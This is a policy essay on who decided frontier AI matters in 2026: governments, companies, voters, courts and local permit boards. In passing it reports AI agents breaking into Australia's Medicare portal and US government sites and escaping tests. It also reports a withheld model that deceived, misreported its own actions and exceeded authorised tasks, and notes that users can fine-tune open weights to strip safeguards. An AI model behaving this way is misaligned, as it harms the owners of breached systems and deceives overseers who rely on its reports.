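In June one order to Anthropic was enough to take Fable 5 offline, but Moonshot can't switch off the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have downloaded, even if a government orders it to. Users can also train the model further to weaken its safeguards or restore some of what Moonshot removed. Countries can still enforce their laws against people who use it openly within their borders. Germany can forbid a hospital to diagnose patients with the model, and the hospital will probably obey, but that won't stop a criminal group abroad from using it to attack the hospital.

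Moonshot therefore made the most important decision, which was how good at hacking the published model would be. The Chinese government could have overruled the company before 4 November. Afterwards even the government could do little, because a ban on new downloads would not remove the copies people already had. A shared rule would have to apply before developers publish the weights, and it would cover this model only if China agreed to it.

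The problem is likely to grow. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that the worst risks now seem to come from the most safety-conscious organisations, because only they have models above a certain level of danger, but he expects this to be temporary. Thresholds based on training computation may also miss later models. Slaughter and May explains that a smaller "student" model can learn much of what a larger one can do with far less computation, and that the EU's guidelines don't count the larger model's computation towards the student's total. A dangerous open-weight student could therefore fall below the EU's threshold and be missed unless the Commission designates it on other grounds.

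### Pooling several markets

The EU's leverage over an AI developer is limited by how much its market is worth to that developer, so one solution is for other countries to join it. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU and others make access to their combined markets depend on agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits.

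In the earlier example, suppose the coalition's markets provide 40 of the developer's 100 in profit, twice the EU's share. Leaving those markets would now cost 40. Applying the training rule everywhere still costs 30, and making a separate version costs 37, so the developer changes its training for the whole world. A coalition can get this result only if it provides more than 30 per cent of the developer's profit, so this one would fail if members providing more than 10 dropped out. The developer would still respond to the longer tests with a separate, later release for the coalition, which costs 9, because testing everywhere first costs 10. The coalition's residents would then get a tested model, while people elsewhere would already have been using it without those tests.

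The coalition's real share is hard to estimate. Most users of the leading American platforms live outside the United States, as Kratsios said in New Delhi, but many of them pay nothing and many live outside the proposed coalition. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* argues that American developers need European revenue to pay for training and data centres, which gives Europe some leverage, "even if it's not much."

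Washington could also respond. After the June order, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, complained that a market of 450 million people had lost access overnight. A coalition that threatens to shut out American models risks the same loss for its own companies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, concludes from the order that other countries are so powerless that Washington can cut them off as an accidental side effect of domestic policy. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute is a little more hopeful. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, he recommends securing access through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats.

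Members would also be tempted to defect, since a country that let a model in early would gain customers and investment while the others were worse off for refusing it. Of the five countries outside the EU that LaForge and Orr suggest as members, only South Africa was among the first signatories of September's call for control of frontier models. Local businesses could also undermine the coalition by switching to open-weight models, which border checks can't keep out.

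Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied already have an AI safety institute or something similar, but none of these institutes has enforcement powers. Each parliament could grant those powers on its own with an ordinary law. Britain is considering legislation to require reports of serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

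Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers it unrealistic for middle powers to seek leverage over frontier development and wants safety advocates in these countries to work on how people use AI. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that one policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. But the adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition, and another participant had met people at American laboratories who want the middle powers to step in.

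Leicht is probably right about changes to training, which cost developers the most and so need the largest coalition. Cheaper demands need a much smaller one. A test that applies only to products on sale would not have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, which the company was running internally. But a country can also make market access depend on how a company behaves. Telling a government promptly that an agent has broken into its systems costs a developer almost nothing, so even Australia might have a large enough market to insist on it.

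## Who made the main decisions about frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 Australia had no law that required an AI developer to report a break-in by one of its agents, so OpenAI chose when to tell the government about the Medicare intrusion. The third step of the erosion argument is that developers make the decisions that states leave open. OpenAI's head of global affairs came close to agreeing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" (Lehane, 2026).

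He was arguing for federal regulation, so he had a reason to stress how little of it exists. The decisions that became public in 2026 are a better guide. We can apply the three tests of influence to each: power to block, knowledge in time and a changed outcome.

### What Australia learned, and when

The Prime Minister's office heard about the 19 June intrusion 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion in its own records and another 29 to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The government took the remaining nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office. According to the timeline in Information Age, OpenAI wrote to an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and nobody noticed the email until a routine check about a day and a half later. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

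The email reached Canberra at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California. By then OpenAI had known about Medicare for four weeks. In his essay, dated 9 September, Lehane argues that the law should require companies to give "prompt written notice" to organisations whose security their models have breached.

It isn't clear that anyone senior at OpenAI decided on the delay. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September and didn't mention the intrusion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that Altman did not know about it then, although others in the company did. Kwon also said staff had thought of the intrusion as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according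 to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and accepted that for now whether to report was their choice. Kwon said that "the representatives of society need to make more decisions."

Those representatives had some trouble getting the companies to appear. In late September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reported that both companies would miss a Senate committee hearing, five days before they came to the inquiry in Sydney.

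Australia could not have blocked the intrusion and did not know about it in time, but it has changed some of what happens next. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a regulator able to impose "significant penalties", according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. He plans to introduce the bill in 2027. His plans were not solely a response to the intrusion, because he had announced in July, before anyone told him about Medicare, that his government would legislate AI standards.

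The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but has not published the full review. The recommendations include considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Marles had said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI broke the law. The police have not opened a criminal investigation. They say they have received no formal report of a crime, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports.

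A duty to report would shorten only the 29 days in the middle. The 54 days before them depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own agents, which an Australian regulator will find hard to check in San Francisco. This may be one reason the government wants companies to train models in Australia, which it believes would give it more "access and influence".

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns,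 as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. None of these people answers to voters. OpenAI attributes the decision to its own standards, but it announced it the day before AI executives went to the White House and after weeks of bad publicity about its agents, so outside pressure may well have played a part.

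Earlier, OpenAI had instead used the same freedom to move quickly. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) relays a New York Times report that employees warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during tests, months before the Hugging Face attack. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. No outsider could overrule the company on either occasion.

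The Astra decision supports the third step of the erosion argument, since a private company made even the cautious choice. It fits less well with the claim that no company can slow down alone, because OpenAI held back without any rule binding its rivals. But OpenAI gave up little. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). A delay of some weeks doesn't show whether OpenAI would shelve a model for a year while Anthropic and Google sold theirs.

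### The White House accord

The day after the Astra announcement, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine sets out the four layers of control that companies with frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
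2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that under the text, companies "should" adopt the controls, and that it "may make sense to codify" them later.

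Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, so the accord required little of them on that point. The administration changed its position more. Its officials had distrusted the leading evaluators, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters who want to slow AI down. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Five weeks before the midterm elections, with most voters telling pollsters they wanted stricter rules, the White House adopted a practice the industry had been asking for. That looks more like companies influencing a government than the reverse, except perhaps for signatories that had made no such commitment before.

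Görgen's main objection is that the auditors report to each company's own board and not to any public authority. A government would therefore learn of a bad audit only if the company chose to share it, whereas shareholders can read the auditor's opinion on a listed company's accounts. Trump also spoke of a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

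On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to convene the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

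The September text had no dates, so the administration did gain a deadline by asking. But if one of the six has not hired an auditor by then, the accord gives officials no way to compel it.

### A standards body without a government

Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create their own organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Görgen, they plan to launch it by early 2027, and one of its tasks would be to define how companies report incidents. Altman told employees that the laboratories would have to build it without the government. Lehane wrote publicly that OpenAI would work on industry standards "with or without government support", and that these would add to federal law, not replace it.

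Governments know about the plan, and Congress or any other legislature could override the body's standards with an ordinary law. It is not yet clear whether an objection would change the standards. Timing may matter more than legal power, because legislators who start later will be tempted to borrow definitions that the industry already uses. For example, if the new body required companies to report an intrusion only when a model reaches personal data, the rule would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen any such data.

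### Where Washington overruled a company

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic counts partly against the argument that rapid AI progress erodes government influence. Anthropic had a $200 million defence contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. After it refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

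Two courts reached opposite results because they applied different statutes. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that on 27 August a California judge set aside one designation because the statute behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and a supplier that enforces its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary. The other statute, from 2018, covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington held, by two votes to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation under this statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

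The government could therefore shut Anthropic out of defence work, and did, but it couldn't make the company remove its limits, and Anthropic kept them. The ruling may affect other developers more, because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. A supplier that wants defence contracts now has a reason to ask the Pentagon which refusals it will accept. Neither court decided whether the military ought to use AI for mass surveillance, which is a question for Congress.

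The US government's power over releases is clearer. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release. The White House had dropped an earlier version, with a limit of 90 days, because Trump worried that it would weaken the American lead over China. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing". On 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

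As the department began lifting the controls, it first restored access to Mythos only for organisations the government had approved, Gold reports, so for several days officials chose who could use a private company's product. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, help write standards for future ones and tell the government about malicious use. His letter "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if the company breaks its word or circumstances change, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. After this letter, developers cannot treat the release of their next model as entirely their own decision.

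### The request to pause cryptography research

In the autumn OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The White House sounded calmer in its statement on the accord meeting of 3 December, which repeated that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

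On 5 December 2026 the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

American officials learned of the findings in time because the companies told them before the findings became public. The officials also influenced the outcome, getting at least tighter handling and possibly more, since a company that had quietly paused would have no duty to announce it. Their request probably had more influence than its wording suggested, because the government had switched off a product in June. Other countries whose banks and ministries use the same cryptography had no comparable chance to object, unless American officials or the companies told them privately.

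### Investigators who arrive afterwards

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency could act without a new AI law because it already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

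The FTC's investigation may influence Anthropic before it produces any finding. Anthropic has warned that the probe could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Companies about to sell shares must disclose such risks, so the warning does not prove that any design has changed.

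The European Commission has moved more slowly. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which agents escaped, which may protect the companies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

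### Evaluators and the right to redact

Outsiders sometimes find what a developer has missed. Görgen reports that OpenAI did not notice its agents accessing websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the access.

Both leading developers have since given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask these organizations to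 delay publication.

Redaction can be reasonable, because a full report might give rivals or criminals useful information. However, the company under assessment decides what is too sensitive, as Anthropic did with METR's report on the pace of its research. A government office that could read the full text would solve this problem without publishing anything, but neither arrangement provides for one.

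Evaluators may have led a company to change at least one statement. On 5 November METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected of future models, not on anything it had already observed, so the timing is at most weak evidence that METR influenced the statement.

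### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Who decided | Which outsiders knew beforehand | Who could have blocked it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to tell Australia about Medicare | OpenAI | None in Canberra | Nobody, as no law required notice | Notice within 48 hours in a later case; a bill planned for 2027 |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None known | Nobody outside OpenAI | A successor came out in November |
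| White House accord | Six companies and Trump | Not applicable | Any of the signatories, by refusing | Deadlines in December and January, with no penalties |
| Plan for a standards body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Governments, through the press | Legislatures, by passing their own rules | Nothing yet |
| Removing Claude from defence work | The Pentagon | Anthropic | The courts, which split | Anthropic lost the work and kept its limits |
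| Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic, which had resisted earlier requests | Possibly a court, but nobody tested it | Access returned on conditions |
| Continuing cryptography research | OpenAI and Anthropic | US officials | Probably the US government | Tighter secrecy, with no announced pause |
| Investigating the companies | FTC and European Commission | Not applicable | The courts, on narrow grounds | Demands for documents and testimony |
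| What evaluators may publish | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | Nobody outside, without a new law | Possibly Anthropic's wording on its threshold |

Companies made five of the nine decisions, governments made three, and they made the accord jointly. Governments prevailed where they could use existing laws, such as those on exports, procurement and consumer protection. Companies made the decisions about research, testing and what to disclose about them. The exception was Astra, a decision about a release, where Washington could probably have imposed the same result if OpenAI had not chosen it. No government outside the United States blocked anything.

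These nine decisions are not a random sample, and a different list would change the count. Journalists cover accidents and disputes more than routine releases, so a fair sample would probably include many more decisions that a developer made without outside involvement. All the companies are American. The Chinese government might have far more control over companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, but outsiders see little of its dealings with them. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, including the account of what Altman knew in September.

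The table also has a bias in the opposite direction. It understates officials' influence because it misses cases where they privately persuade a company to drop a plan. The voluntary tests that Trump introduced in June make such omissions more likely, because officials classify the benchmarking. If officials talked a company out of a release in August, neither side had much reason to announce it.

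## How much influence citizens have

Companies and governments made all nine of those decisions about frontier AI. Citizens may still have had some effect, because several of the decisions followed months of public anger. People can act through elections, state laws, courts, building permits, their jobs, organised deliberation and protest, and we can ask whether each of these changed a decision.

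### What people say they want

The table gives questions from four American surveys and one international survey, all from 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the Quinnipiac results, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the sample details. The Reuters/Ipsos results appear in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers the AP-NORC survey, and Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) gives the international figures.

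| Survey | Dates and sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 8 February to 13 May; 41,113 adults in 35 countries, plus separate US surveys | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in the next 20 years? | Fewer: 55% in the median high-income country, 36% in the median middle-income one |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 US adults | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | Safely 73%, ahead 23% |
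| Quinnipiac | 24 to 27 September; 1,202 US adults (±3.5 points) | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Yes 86%, no 9% |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September; 2,140 US adults (±2.9 points) | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8%, about right a quarter |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October; 3,526 registered voters (±2 points) | Does the Trump administration take AI's risks seriously enough? | Not enough or not at all 57% |

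These views cross party lines. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 42 per cent of registered voters trusted the Democrats more on AI and 29 per cent the Republicans. Another 13 per cent volunteered that there was no difference. In the AP-NORC survey the figures were 23 and 21 per cent, and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job. AP-NORC surveyed all adults, not just registered voters, but most of the difference between the polls probably arises because AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer.

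People's policy choices also depend on the alternatives they are offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, says that 57 per cent would rather ban a local data centre than have one built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with required safeguards, more chose that than the ban.

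The same problem affects comparisons between countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern. Pew Research Center's *Social media and democracy around the world* reports a survey, also of 37 countries, in which people in 34 tended to expect fewer jobs and more inequality. Both findings can be right, since a person may look forward to using AI and still expect other people to lose their jobs because of it.

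Americans agree much less about shared international rules than about safety. In a survey of 1,002 registered voters on 15 to 18 May 2026, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it. The public therefore doesn't clearly want the shared rules that the erosion argument recommends.

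Polls are poor at showing how much people care. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent want more regulation, but that AI ranks behind inflation and the economy. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society, yet half said it was good for them personally. Someone who holds both views may well support stricter rules for companies but vote based on the price of petrol.

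### The elections of November 2026

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026. A super PAC is a campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

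| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still open | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Both networks therefore received money from AI developers or their executives. Citizens without such money had to choose between candidates the two sides had already helped or attacked.

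Leading the Future's success rate is misleading because it backed many people in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal election records and found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together and finds that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. Their largest AI-related spending in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost after two committees spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

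The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost despite the larger sum spent on his side, so the race is weak evidence that the industry's money can decide an election. The spending against him may still have frightened other legislators, which Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project believes was its purpose, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

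The Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping to shape key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe how the Democrats Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used that anger against Republican incumbents and won. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor". But a voter can name many major factors, and the Democrats led on all seven issues in Quinnipiac's September poll, so they might have won without the AI issue.

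Voters have elected new members of Congress, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, but this hasn't yet changed any decision on frontier AI. Any federal law they propose will usually need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who opposes strict regulation, while the industry only has to block it. The prospect of the election may have influenced policy more than the result has so far, since the White House signed its voluntary accord with developers five weeks before the vote.

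Campaign spending also did not guarantee that candidates would back the donors' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose.

### State laws and attempts to override them

States have gone further than Congress. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

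These laws help officials and voters learn about some dangers in time, but neither requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company such as OpenAI. The California law defines critical incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it would probably not have covered the Medicare intrusion. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report to California, not Australia.

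The federal government has repeatedly tried to pre-empt such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order meant to block state rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump's relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money. Congress had passed neither pre-emption nor federal safety rules by the election, and the two super PAC networks still disagree about whether it should override the states.

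The Senate vote is one of the clearer cases in which elected representatives stopped something the largest companies wanted. Voters were not the only influence, since governors and state attorneys general from both parties had lobbied against the ban. Public opinion was on the same side, at least by June 2026, when overriding state laws was the least popular of the proposals the AI Policy Institute tested. But voters don't favour state regulation in particular. In the Fox News poll, 39 per cent wanted state governments to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, compared with 51 per cent for the federal government and 54 per cent for the industry.

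### What courts can do

People who have suffered a specific harm can sue. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In November 2025 the company stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then it faced other lawsuits and pressure from politicians, so Garcia's case was probably one of several causes.

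Authors also won a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic in 2025 over its use of pirated copies of their books. But the judge had already held that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use. The case therefore changed what developers must pay for books without giving authors a veto over training.

Suing over an AI model is much harder before it has hurt anyone. A plaintiff in an American federal court normally has to show an actual or imminent injury, and a general fear of the next model is rarely enough. Courts are therefore better at compensating victims than at giving citizens influence over a model's release.

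Companies can use the courts against citizens too. Hill County, Texas, imposed a one-year ban on data centres in rural areas, then rescinded it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). But in California, a judge halted a million-square-foot data centre complex because county officials had broken the state's environmental law, according to The Brockovich Report's *Another One Bites The Dust*.

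### Local permits for data centres

Citizens have had more influence through local permits than through any other channel, because American towns and counties have considerable power over what companies build there.

Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, and filed plans for four data centre buildings there in July 2026. After residents objected, the company agreed in October never to build data centres on the site and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). The county's roughly 233 existing data centre buildings provide some 39 per cent of its budget, so its officials had strong financial reasons to approve the plan. The case meets all three tests, since residents knew about the plan early, their representatives could contest it, and the outcome changed.

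National totals depend on what researchers count. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) covers the next quarter, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports $64 billion halted between July and September. These figures add up to $262 billion, almost the same total as in Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The match is partly a coincidence, because Heatmap counts only cancellations and places about half of them in the third quarter.

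The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). We can't subtract the value of cancelled projects from that total, because the money would have been spent over several years and some companies will build elsewhere. Some early proposals were also speculative and might have failed anyway. Still, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, which is a high rate for any kind of protest.

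Opposition to data centres has spread from towns to states. State legislators introduced more than 300 bills on them in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Texas, which welcomed the industry for years, paused construction of around 1,800 data centres until officials could audit their effects on communities, water and the power grid. Another 43 cities voted in November to restrict data centres.

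Residents have less influence when they learn of a plan late. Two officials in Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed non-disclosure agreements with a developer as early as February 2024. The city council then made a zoning change that allowed data centres, and approved a preliminary agreement in a closed meeting in March 2025. Most residents heard about the $1.6 billion project that summer, according to UA.News' *Menomonie, US, suspends $1.6 billion data center project*. The mayor halted the project after protests, and the council adopted new zoning rules in January. The developer can apply again.

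This influence covers where companies build data centres and on what terms. If enough towns refuse, computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive, which may slow every developer. But a county board can't favour careful developers over careless ones, because it usually doesn't know which models a data centre will run. Most residents were worried mainly about electricity bills, water and noise, which companies can settle with money, and were not trying to influence AI. President Trump urged developers in October to pay communities a "dividend" for accepting data centres. If that works, local opposition could fall without any change in how companies develop AI.

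### Work and unions

Workers can influence how employers use AI if they can strike. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and their contract stopped studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. It also required studios to tell writers when material came from AI. The contract does not affect which models developers build.

Few people can do the same, because only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expects self-driving lorries to threaten his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

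Employees of AI developers have more leverage, partly because they are hard to replace. After the campaign against Bores, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he dropped a planned $25 million donation. They were objecting to political spending, though, and there is less evidence that employees have changed which models a laboratory trains.

### A public exercise at Anthropic

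Organised deliberation is meant to show what people would decide if they had time to consider a question and hear one another. The best-known exercise run with an AI developer took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for a chatbot to follow. The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region.

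Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. The organisers removed irrelevant or duplicate statements, kept those with wide agreement across the opinion groups that the software identified, and turned them into principles for training.

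About half of the public's principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic had written. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained two small models, one on each list. They performed about equally on language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's list showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

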